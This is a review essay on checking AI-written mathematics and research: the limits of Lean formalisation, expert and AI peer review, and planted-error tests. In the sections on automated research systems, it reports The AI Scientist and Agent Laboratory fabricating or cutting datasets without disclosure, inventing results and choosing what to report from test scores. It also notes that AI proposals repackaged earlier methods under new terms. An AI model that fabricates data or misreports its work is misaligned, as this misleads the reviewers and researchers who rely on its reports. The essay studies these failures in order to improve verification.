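Until recently, formalisation took too much work for most papers. Hales writes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had formalised a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers.

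### What the reviewer still has to check

A person still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, recalls an example from a dialogue that Timothy Gowers imagined in 2000. A mathematician asks a computer whether this statement is true:

For every δ > 0 and every large enough N, each set of at least δN numbers from 1 to N contains a, a + d and a + 2d for some a and d.

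The mathematician means three different, evenly spaced numbers, and proving that the set contains them is difficult. Klaus Roth did so in 1953. But the formal statement also allows d to be 0, so one can choose any a in the set and all three numbers are the same. Lean would accept this one-line proof because it does prove the statement as written. A paper could then announce Roth's theorem and truthfully report that Lean had checked the proof, even though the proof established nothing of interest.

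Misstatements that make a theorem false are less dangerous than those that make it too easy to prove. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's last theorem whose author forgot that Lean counts 0 as a natural number. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and Lean's kernel will not accept a proof of it. But the kernel will accept a valid proof of a statement that is too easy. If developers reward an AI system for every proof that Lean accepts, they may therefore select for statements that are easier than the intended ones.

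Many formal statements in the OpenAI release fall short of their papers' main claims, although OpenAI never said otherwise. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena found around 38 (13%) whose code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

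Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that 42% of the papers came with a complete Lean certificate of correctness. Xena's figure of around 45%, from a month later, counts papers with any Lean code, whatever it proves. It may be higher because it includes partial formalisations, or because OpenAI had added more code, as it had said it would. If the code for 13% of these papers also omits the main theorem, only about 39% of all the papers have code that states it.

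Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena reported that many of the papers still lacked some of the tests needed to rely on the Lean code, though it said it had no reason to expect failures.

Some of these comparisons are easy and others are very long, because a statement also depends on the definitions of its terms. People have carefully checked Mathlib's definitions, so the following figures exclude them.

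| Formal statement | What a reader has to check |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's result on the zeros of the zeta function | 9 lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of crucial definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 lines |

The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of every finite group. In 2026, the AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of it that used an AI-generated library for the definitions. Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and considers the proof the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. This is partly reasonable, because if Axiom's system had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the argument fails if a definition is so loose that it admits groups that don't belong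 on the list, because that makes the theorem easier to prove.

Someone other than the author also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's last theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the work until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, far more than most referees have.

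### Refereeing 722 papers

At nine hours per paper, in the middle of the range that Greiffenhagen's interviewees gave for mathematics papers, one referee would need about 6,500 hours, or 162 forty-hour weeks, to read all 722 papers. The 30 First Proof referees would need 14 of their two-day meetings to read every paper once between them.

Nine hours per paper is probably too low. The 199-page paper on the zeta function alone would take 80 hours at the June referees' pace of about 24 minutes per page. The mathematician Henry Wilton, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), cared a lot about at least 13 of the problems and expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months. At nine hours each, 13 papers would take about three weeks. Wilton's first impression was that the write-ups varied wildly in quality. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*,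 found that the write-ups could be hard to understand and lacked citations, and invited volunteers to improve them.

The work is also hard to divide because few people are qualified to check any one paper. Xiaolei Wu wrote in the same collection of reactions that the release covered almost all the major open problems in group theory. Specialists in that field would have to check many difficult papers at about the same time.

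If 45% of the papers have suitable Lean code, and comparing a formal statement with its paper takes an hour, the total falls only from 6,500 hours to about 3,900. Nearly all the remaining time goes to papers without suitable code.

OpenAI's 2022 plan for alignment research relied on evaluation being much easier than production. That may be true when people do both. With these AI-written manuscripts, a referee would spend nine hours on a paper, while the model needed the equivalent of three hours for an average result, and many results take up more than one paper.

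### A few certified papers or many reliable ones

Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, described this problem a year before the release. He imagined an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are correct, and said he would not rely on it. To find the flawed paper, he would have to read all 100, and he might still miss the error. At nine hours per paper, referees would spend 900 hours finding each flawed one, even if they never missed an error. He would much prefer a system that produces ten papers a year with formally verified proofs, provided he had learned to read the formal statements well enough to know they matched what he intended.

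The case for certification is stronger when results build on one another. If a theorem depends on ten unchecked papers, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct, there is a 90% chance that all ten are correct. With 50 papers, the chance is 61%. The OpenAI papers already depend on one another. Leech and colleagues report that the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers relies on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. That problem asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions.

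One objection is that mathematicians already use a published literature in which more than one paper in 100 may well be flawed. Kontorovich replies that they have learned to judge how far to trust a human-written paper, for example from the quality of its exposition and its handling of special cases. He argues that these signals no longer help to tell papers apart when they all come from one AI system. The First Proof results support him, since good writing was a poor guide to whether a proof was correct. But he may overestimate how well people judge human work, since the proofs for Adam and OCB2 came from competent human authors and still misled readers for years.

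Kontorovich goes further and says that any error rate above zero makes such a tool unusable for mathematics. That standard would rule out most human mathematics too. How much an error matters depends on how the reader will use the paper. Kontorovich accepts that someone looking for a promising method can learn from a paper that is probably correct, but a single wrong proof can put an encryption standard at risk. Some counterexamples are also quick to check even if they were very hard to find, and 78 of the 372 OpenAI results are counterexamples.

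Mathematicians may also no longer have to choose between many papers and certified ones. In September 2025, Kontorovich could not even state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, because the libraries lacked the necessary definitions. Thirteen months later, hundreds of the OpenAI papers came with Lean code. If AI systems can easily formalise their own proofs, referees could concentrate on the statements and definitions.

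However, speed could make that part harder. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are optimistic about AI but warn that a badly done mass formalisation would probably do lasting damage. For example, hundreds of later theorems could rely on an incorrect definition in a shared library. A certificate also does little to help people understand a result, and Nicholas Williams, in the reactions collected by Proofs and Prompts, described understanding as the goal of mathematics.

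### What can and cannot be formalised

Researchers can in principle formalise almost any mathematical argument, including the theory behind computer science and machine learning. Alonso (2026), in *Weekly reads*, lists a Lean proof of the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which gives the conditions under which a learner can generalise from examples. Dhruv Gupta formalised it in three weeks. Alonso also lists work in Isabelle, another proof assistant, on verifying neural networks with intervals. Such methods can prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range, but not that those limits are the right ones.

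Proof checkers also don't test a proof's assumptions. Lean would have exposed the errors in the proofs about Adam and OCB2, but it could not have shown that Adam's theorem applies to neural networks or that OCB2's block cipher is secure. Nobody has proved that the block ciphers in use are secure, and cryptographers trust them because attacks have failed.

Claims about what happened in an experiment are even harder to verify formally. Software can recompute a medical trial's statistics from its data, but it cannot prove that the investigators assigned patients at random. A proof assistant also could not catch most of the errors that editors planted in medical manuscripts.

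Arguments about terms with no agreed definition, such as "fair" or "safe", fall between these cases. A researcher can write a formal definition and prove a theorem about it. The reviewer then has to decide whether the definition matches what people mean by the word, without an established mathematical concept to compare it with.

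## Expert ratings of AI-written research proposals and papers

A mathematical proof contains the reasoning a referee has to check, but a paper about an experiment only describes what the researchers did, so even a careful referee can miss a fault that the paper leaves out. A research proposal gives a referee even less to check, because nobody has run the experiment yet. Experts have rated AI-written proposals and papers despite these limits, and later work has tested how reliable those ratings are.

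### Rating ideas from their text

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research proposals by people with proposals by an AI system. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing each proposed a project on better ways of prompting language models, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test, experts could not tell the rewritten human and AI proposals apart.

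Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing who or what had written them, and spent an average of 32 minutes on each review. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the AI proposals 5.6 for novelty and the human ones 4.8. They also found the AI proposals somewhat more exciting. The differences in feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall score were small enough to be due to chance.

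The human proposals were probably not their authors' best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 authors thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

Reviewers also agreed little with one another. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and compared which ideas each half ranked near the top or bottom, the halves agreed 56% of the time, with 50% expected by chance. Agreement on the same measure was 72% for papers about language models submitted to ICLR in 2024. Overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting an idea seemed (0.85) but hardly at all with how feasible it seemed (0.10).

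### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out some of these ideas. The researchers chose their topics but were assigned ideas at random. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They worked for an average of 103 hours, then each wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers rated the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

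| Score (1 to 10) | 19 human ideas, before → after | 24 AI ideas, before → after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell further than those of the human ideas on all four measures, by more than chance would easily explain. The AI ideas ended up below the human ideas on every measure, but those differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted once. Most became significant when each of the 181 reviews counted separately, but that overstates the evidence because several reviews covered the same project.

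In the first round, reviewers had to guess how the experiments would turn out. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". In the second round, reviewers could see weak results and also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and heavy computing requirements, which first-round reviewers had rarely mentioned.

Some AI proposals appealed to reviewers because they promised too much. One called for native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judges. Researchers made this kind of substitution in six projects based on AI ideas and none based on human ideas. When Si and colleagues left those six out, ratings of the AI ideas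 still fell significantly further than those of the human ideas. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist, which a reviewer could have discovered by looking it up.

The way the AI ideas were selected may explain part of the fall. Each human author submitted one idea, while the AI system generated 4,000 per topic, about 200 of them distinct. The system ranked the distinct ideas using a model that had done fairly well at predicting which of two papers a conference had accepted. The top-ranked ideas were therefore the ones that most resembled accepted papers, whether or not they would work.

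Chance probably played a part too. Across the whole 2024 study, the AI ideas led the human ones by 0.4 to 0.5 points in expected effectiveness, but among the 43 ideas that researchers carried out, the lead was 1.17 points. If the additional lead came from chance in the ratings, it would have disappeared in any second round of reviews, even without an experiment. That could account for up to about 0.8 points of the AI ideas' extra fall in effectiveness, leaving about one point that chance would not explain.

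The study shows that reviewers overrated the AI ideas as a group, but it provides weaker evidence about whether they could identify the better ideas within a group. The correlation between an AI idea's effectiveness scores before and after the experiment was 0.17, but with only 24 ideas, the true value could plausibly be between about −0.25 and 0.54. Disagreement among reviewers would also have lowered the correlation.

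These ratings cannot provide a detection rate either. A sensible plan can fail because its method doesn't work, so a reviewer who wrongly expected it to succeed hasn't necessarily missed an error in the argument. All the ideas were also about prompting, and the AI ones came from a 2024 model.

### Telling experts to look for copying

The first-round reviewers had been most impressed by the novelty of the AI proposals, but some of the ideas were not new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-written documents and told them to assume plagiarism and search for the source. Thirty-six were proposals newly generated by a slightly reduced version of Si's system, and four were examples that Si's team had published. The other ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that runs experiments and writes them up.

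The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and a 4 meant that much of it came from two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier papers' authors to check these scores, and they confirmed a 4 or 5 for 12 documents (24%). The total is 18 (36%) if it includes scores of 4 or 5 that nobody confirmed, in some cases because the earlier papers' authors could not be reached.

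One of the 12, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", was an example from Si's team. Its method matched, step for step, that of a 2023 paper on estimating how confident a language model is, but it used new terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The reviewers in Si's study had not noticed the match.

Those reviewers linked to existing papers in 80 of their 298 reviews to explain why an idea was not novel. But they had about half an hour to judge several qualities of each proposal, and no reason to suspect that an author had disguised someone else's method. Gupta and Pruthi's experts had only one thing to look for, and most of them could choose three of five proposals in their own field. The difference between the two groups therefore cannot be attributed to the instruction alone.

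Telling experts to presume plagiarism may make them search harder, but it may also make them more likely to see copying where there is little. In four cases, the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the expert's score by at least two points. Gupta and Pruthi included no human-written proposals, so they could not measure a false-alarm rate or show that AI systems copy more than people do. A better test would mix human and AI proposals and give the instruction to a random half of the experts.

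There is still good reason to expect the instruction to help, because the evidence of copying is in a different paper, which reviewers may never open unless they have a reason to look for it. Panse and colleagues found that telling people to check a proof hardly changed how they read it, but those readers already had the proof in front of them. Tests of automatic detectors also suggest that finding the source is the hard part. Two language models recognised about 89% of deliberately plagiarised proposals when given the source, but only 51% and 69% when they had to search for it.

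This study concerns false claims of originality more than unsound arguments, because a copied method can still work well. But a reviewer may need to look beyond the text to detect either problem.

### Failed experiments and made-up numbers

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran The AI Scientist with the language model GPT-4o to look for ways to save energy in systems that recommend products or films. Five of its 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. One that did run improved accuracy but used more computing power, although it was meant to use less.

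Many faults in the resulting manuscripts were easy to see, including missing figures, repeated sections and the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Several manuscripts also contained made-up numerical results. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version of the evaluation found incorrect or invented numbers in four of the seven manuscripts. A reviewer cannot tell a plausible invented number from a measured one without the experiment's output.

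Newer models are less likely to leave a placeholder in a paper, which makes the manuscript look better, but the numbers may still be wrong. In SciIntegrity-Bench, a 2026 test, AI systems failed or produced flawed output in 34.2% of 231 runs on tasks designed to tempt them into bad research practice.

### Faults that the manuscript hid

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, studied how such faults arise in two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. The systems had to develop a method for sorting sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, test it and write a paper. The researchers looked for five faults:

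- **Favourable benchmarks:** testing the method on datasets where it is easy to do well.
- **Data leakage:** letting the method learn from the data that should test it.
- **Metric misuse:** choosing or replacing the measure of success inappropriately.
- **Post hoc selection:** trying several methods on the test data and reporting only the best.
- **Dataset fabrication:** replacing or cutting down the data without saying so.

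Reading a paper may not be enough to detect post hoc selection. Suppose 20 methods guess at random on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The best of them will typically score about 53%. A paper that reports only this method could be identical to one by a researcher who tried a single method and scored 53%, although the first result is much weaker evidence that the method works.

To test for this fault, Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments and let it select the best. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst results during development had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%, so both systems were using test scores to decide what to report.

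Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) discovered dataset fabrication while testing for data leakage, as they report in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, an earlier version of the study. They secretly made 20% or 30% of the labels wrong, which should have limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported at least 97% accuracy. It had used an invented or reduced dataset rather than learned from the test data, and the papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory changed the data in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. A reader who did not know about the wrong labels would have seen only a successful method.

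### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, following hand-written rules for each of the five faults, could find them. No human reviewers took part. Half the projects the model examined contained the fault it was looking for. In the 2026 version, the model was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the manuscript, little better than guessing. It was right 81.5% of the time when it also had the generated code and a log of the system's decisions and intermediate results.

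The 2025 version had lower overall figures, 51.4% and 74.0%, but it gives hit rates and false-alarm rates for four of the faults:

| Fault | Origin | Manuscript only: hits / false alarms | With logs and code: hits / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable benchmarks | Natural | 67% / 52% | 87% / 42% |
| Post hoc selection | Natural | 32% / 25% | 67% / 27% |
| Data leakage | Planted | 47% / 56% | 83% / 22% |
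| Metric misuse | Planted | 42% / 44% | 76% / 29% |

Across all four, d′ rose from about 0.07 to 1.3, so the logs and code helped the auditor tell faulty projects from clean ones and did not just make it flag more projects. It still wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects.

The planted faults probably exaggerate the benefit of giving auditors logs and code. To plant data leakage, for example, the researchers changed a project's code and then altered its logs to match. If they left the manuscript unchanged, no auditor could have found the fault in it. Accuracy rose by about 30 points on average for the two planted faults and about 16 points for the two natural ones. The smaller figure is a better guide to the benefit in practice, though it comes from an older model with rules written for these particular faults.

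Human experts would face the same problem, because they cannot read what a manuscript omits. It is unknown whether they would benefit as much from seeing the logs and code. Logs can be very long, and the reviewers in Si's 2025 study, who received each project's code as well as its paper, spent an average of only 52.5 minutes per review. Luo and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help read the logs. They recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for all AI-generated research, but acknowledge that their method may miss faults that leave no trace in either.

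### AI-written papers that passed review

For *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) submitted three manuscripts written by the AI system The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. They gave one of the three manuscripts scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The team withdrew it, as planned, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

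Getting at least one of the three papers accepted was fairly easy. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three typical papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. The team had also picked the most promising output at each stage, though nobody edited the manuscripts. When the team's own researchers reviewed the three papers, they judged one good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

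Luo and colleagues mention two other systems with accepted papers, Carl at an ICLR 2025 workshop and Zochi at the ACL 2025 main conference, a leading venue for language research. Human experts checked the output of both systems at three stages, so these acceptances are weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

Acceptance does not show that any of these papers was sound. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations, errors in experiments and inaccurate citations among The AI Scientist's common failures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes similar problems in other attempts at AI-run research, such as experiments that ran only once, which made it impossible to tell a real effect from chance. But the fact that these problems are common does not show that a particular accepted paper had them.

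To estimate how often reviewers accept faulty AI-written papers, investigators would have to rerun the code from a set of accepted papers and compare the results and logs with what the papers report. They would have to do the same for rejected papers to find out whether reviewers had filtered out the worse ones. These checks would still be needed if AI systems did the reviewing, since AI reviewers in one test accepted up to 82% of papers whose experiments had never taken place.

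## AI reviewers tested on papers with planted errors

Reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial spent nearly two hours on each paper and reported about three in ten of its major planted errors. A language model can read the same paper in minutes, recompute its percentages and repeat the review for a few cents, so AI reviewers might catch some of the errors that people miss. Researchers have tested this in much the same way, by planting errors in papers.

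In an early test, Liu and Shah (2023) prepared 13 short computer-science papers with one deliberate error each, and GPT-4 found seven of the errors. It did worse when they asked it for a general review than when they asked it specifically to look for errors.

Xi and colleagues built a much larger and harder test in 2025. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 insert errors that undermined the main claims of machine-learning papers. They then told a fresh copy of the same model that a paper contained an error and asked where it was. They discarded every error that the copy found or had judged too easy, which removed 61% of Gemini's errors and 93% of GPT 5's. Five models then read 713 altered papers and listed up to ten suspect passages in each, from most to least serious.

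GPT 5 did best, with at least one of the passages it named matching the planted error in 39.1% of the papers, though its first choice matched in only 9.0%. Grok 4's first choice was almost as accurate (8.8%), but its full list included the error in only 23.4% of the papers. GPT 5 typically named nine passages and Grok 4 four or five, so some of GPT 5's lead came from making more guesses. Xi and colleagues scored only whether a model pointed to the right passage, not whether it could explain the error, and they did not test the models on unaltered papers. Because of the filters, 39.1% is also a poor guide to how many errors GPT 5 would find in ordinary flawed papers.

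### One hundred errors in psychology papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The first set of errors was too easy for current models, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting information. For example, Litvak deleted the sentence in one paper that explained how its main measure was calculated.

GPT-5.5, set to a high level of reasoning, found 71 of the 100 errors. The commercial tool Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. Refine, another commercial tool, found 57 at about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5. Together, the systems found 93. Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

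Litvak describes the models' errors as only partly correlated, which is why combining the models helps. But if the eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them missed a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. In fact, they all missed seven out of 100 errors. A twelfth similar system would probably not have caught many of those seven.

Systems that found more errors also tended to write more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Reviewer3 made 125. Together the eleven systems made 3,641, or about 364 per paper, and an editor would have to sort through these to benefit from the combined detection rate. Many comments must have been duplicates. Nobody checked how many of the rest were correct, so the test gives no false-alarm rate and cannot show whether the best systems were better at telling errors from sound work or only flagged more.

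The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak deleted a paper's information about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study before running it) and its statement that the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked.

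Omissions are harder to notice than wrong numbers because the reviewer needs an idea of what the paper should contain. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models were bad at identifying text deleted from a document even when they could see both versions. It is also harder to decide whether an omission is an error. Many sound papers lack a statement about unreported measures, so a reviewer who asked every author for one would raise many objections that did not reveal a flaw.

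A language model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of the errors and matches by hand, so a few of the 100 planted errors may not be real errors. These limitations could explain differences of a few points between systems, but not the gap between 71 and 30. Litvak also cites a 2026 study of papers from eight fields, in which the best system found 71.6% of the planted errors.

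### Errors by type and severity

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* adds a comparison with unaltered papers, which the tests above lacked. The researchers planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints and tested twelve AI reviewers. Each paper had one unaltered version and three altered ones, each containing a misrepresented citation, a wrong number, a mathematical error and a "general" problem, such as a typo or a contradiction. Across the three altered versions, nearly every paper had a subtle, a clear and a blatant error of each type.

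One subtle error changed the start of a sum from n = 1 to n = 0, which makes the first term divide by zero because each term is divided by n². A blatant one changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140 in an abstract, while a table in the paper still listed 14. The next table shows the average share of errors found, excluding two reviewers that found almost nothing.

| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle / clear / blatant | Machine learning: subtle / clear / blatant |
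|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% / 13% / 24% | 22% / 31% / 52% |
| Numbers | 54% / 59% / 72% | 57% / 70% / 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% / 40% / 59% | 55% / 59% / 64% |
| General | 54% / 41% / 69% | 71% / 45% / 81% |

Blatant errors were the easiest to find, but the reviewers still missed about three quarters of the blatant citation errors in astrophysics. The dip in the last row arises because the "subtle" general errors were mostly typos and the like, such as "affect" in place of "effect", while the "clear" ones included appeals to evidence that the paper never presents, such as "preliminary checks" mentioned nowhere else. The reviewers were better at spotting the typos than the missing evidence.

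OpenReviewer-8B, one of the two reviewers left out of the table, is a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. It found under 2% of the errors, so training on reviews evidently did not teach it to find mistakes.

The other reviewers' results varied widely. In the next table, the "short" prompt is one sentence asking for a referee report, and the "long" prompt has nearly 6,000 words of instructions on what to check. Each cell gives the astrophysics result first and the machine-learning result second.

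| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% / 53% | 80% / 91% | 74% / 78% | 82% / 84% | 71% / 77% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18% / 58% | 80% / 91% | 76% / 91% | 73% / 84% | 61% / 81% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27% / 60% | 91% / 87% | 71% / 71% | 56% / 76% | 61% / 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9% / 13% | 56% / 56% | 33% / 40% | 49% / 67% | 37% / 44% |
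| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4% / 0% | 13% / 4% | 2% / 11% | 27% / 29% | 12% / 11% |

Skepthical is the researchers' own system. It combines several models and has separate modules for the four types of error, which it checks partly with algebra software, computer code and copies of the cited papers. The test might have favoured Skepthical because its modules match the types of error planted, but its mathematics module identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that the whole system found in astrophysics. The parts of the system that read the paper as a whole caught most of the other 24.

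Claude Code is an agent that can run programs and download papers. With the short prompt, it read the astrophysics papers without writing any code and found 29% of the errors. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 scripts and found 61%. Like the human experts who took citations on trust, it never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical had to download cited papers, which probably explains much of its lead on citations in astrophysics.

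In machine learning, looking up the sources gave no advantage. A reader who knew the field could reject 14 of the 45 citation errors there from memory, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper. In astrophysics, such a reader could reject only four. The models' knowledge of the machine-learning literature also seemed better. New research in an obscure field is more like the astrophysics case, or even harder to check from memory.

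The benefit of combining reviewers also depended on the type of error, and was greatest for errors that both already detected well. In astrophysics, whether Skepthical detected a citation or numerical error was almost unrelated to whether Claude Code did. Based on the published rates and correlations, the two together would have missed about 2% of the wrong numbers but about 40% of the citation errors.

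### False alarms on unaltered papers

Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers and 99 to the machine-learning ones. AI judges and checking software classed three of the astrophysics objections (2.8%) and four of the machine-learning ones (4.0%) as clearly false. Most of the other reviewers had false-objection rates below 10%. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. Across the leading systems combined, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical's own mathematics module checked these objections, which may have favoured Skepthical.

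The false alarm rates are probably less accurate than the detection rates. The AI judges agreed closely on whether a review had found a planted error (the correlation between any two judges was at least 0.90), but less on whether a general objection to an unaltered paper was valid (0.32 to 0.58). One of the researchers checked the detection verdicts for a single paper and agreed with 127 of 132, but nobody made a similar check of the false alarms.

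Skepthical also averaged about seven objections per unaltered paper. Most may have been valid, but an editor who rejected any paper that drew an objection would have rejected nearly all of them. Editors therefore cannot use the number of objections to tell sound papers from unsound ones, and someone still has to decide which objections are serious.

In some cases, changing the prompt moved detections and false objections together. On astrophysics papers, a 471-word prompt that named the four types of error raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 61% to 69%, but also raised the share of its objections that were false from 9% to 17%. The prompt seems to have made GPT-5.5 object more readily. Claude Opus 4.7 detected about 53% of the errors with either this prompt or the long one, but 19% of its objections were false with this prompt and 5% with the long one. The more detailed instructions seem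 to have made Claude better at telling real errors from sound work.

### Why the human trials are not a baseline

The best AI reviewers in the two 2026 studies found roughly 70% to 80% of the errors, compared with about 30% for the *BMJ* reviewers. But these figures don't show that AI reviewers are more than twice as good as people.

One reason is that the people who build a test control how hard it is. If Litvak had kept the first set of errors, the models would have scored far higher without being more capable. Many of the planted numerical errors also contradict something else in the same paper, so a system that can compare every pair of numbers is well suited to finding them. A flawed method of randomisation can't be found this way because it doesn't contradict anything else in the paper.

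The tasks differed too. The longer prompts specified which kinds of error the models should look for, but the *BMJ* asked people for ordinary reviews. Some of those reviewers may have stopped once they had enough reason to reject, whereas a model that makes 50 comments on a paper has not stopped early. Neither of the 2026 studies included human reviewers. A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same altered and unaltered manuscripts with the same instructions, and the scorers would not know who wrote each review. It would also need current models, since GPT-5.5 is older than the GPT-6 models used in the third round of First Proof.

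### Experts judge the criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human and AI reviewers on the same papers, without planting errors in them. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the referees' original reports, and had three AI agents review the versions the referees had read. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms. They also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

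| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important. Of the three models' leads over the best human reviewer in the last column, only GPT-5.2's is larger than chance would easily explain.

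Part of the advantage may come from the format. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, while human reviews contained nearly nine on average, including small points that lowered the average importance. The AI criticisms also came with quotations and comments laid out as evidence, which may have made them look stronger. Two scientists who rated the same criticism gave it the same importance grade about 60% of the time.

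A single AI reviewer raised 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, and a second human reviewer raised 26%. All three AI reviewers together raised 46%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct. AI reviewers can add to what people find, although these figures do not measure how many flaws all the reviewers, human and AI, missed.

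The AI reviewers repeated one another much more than people did. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviewers, about 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. This seems to conflict with the large gain Litvak found from combining systems. A likely explanation is that reviewers limited to five criticisms all choose the most prominent problems, while the problems that few reviewers find appear further down a long list.

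In their comments, the scientists complained most often that the AI reviewers did not know what was normal in a field. They also reported 37 cases in which an AI reviewer said something was missing from a paper when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, criticised a study of air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper devoted an equation and several lines to the correction. Together with Litvak's results, this suggests that AI reviewers are unreliable about omissions, both missing real ones and reporting false ones.

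The AI reviewers' clearest advantage was in checking a paper's claims against its source code. The scientists gave 28 examples of this, and one scientist admitted to rarely doing it because it takes too long. Such checks could expose some of the faults that automated research systems leave out of their manuscripts.

### Checking the First Proof solutions

Barkallah and colleagues compared AI verifiers with the referees who had graded the First Proof solutions in June. Of the 39 solutions, they kept 16 on which the referees had agreed (13 flawed and 3 correct), and extracted 24 distinct errors from the referees' reports. To get credit for finding an error, a verifier had to identify the right passage and give the right reason.

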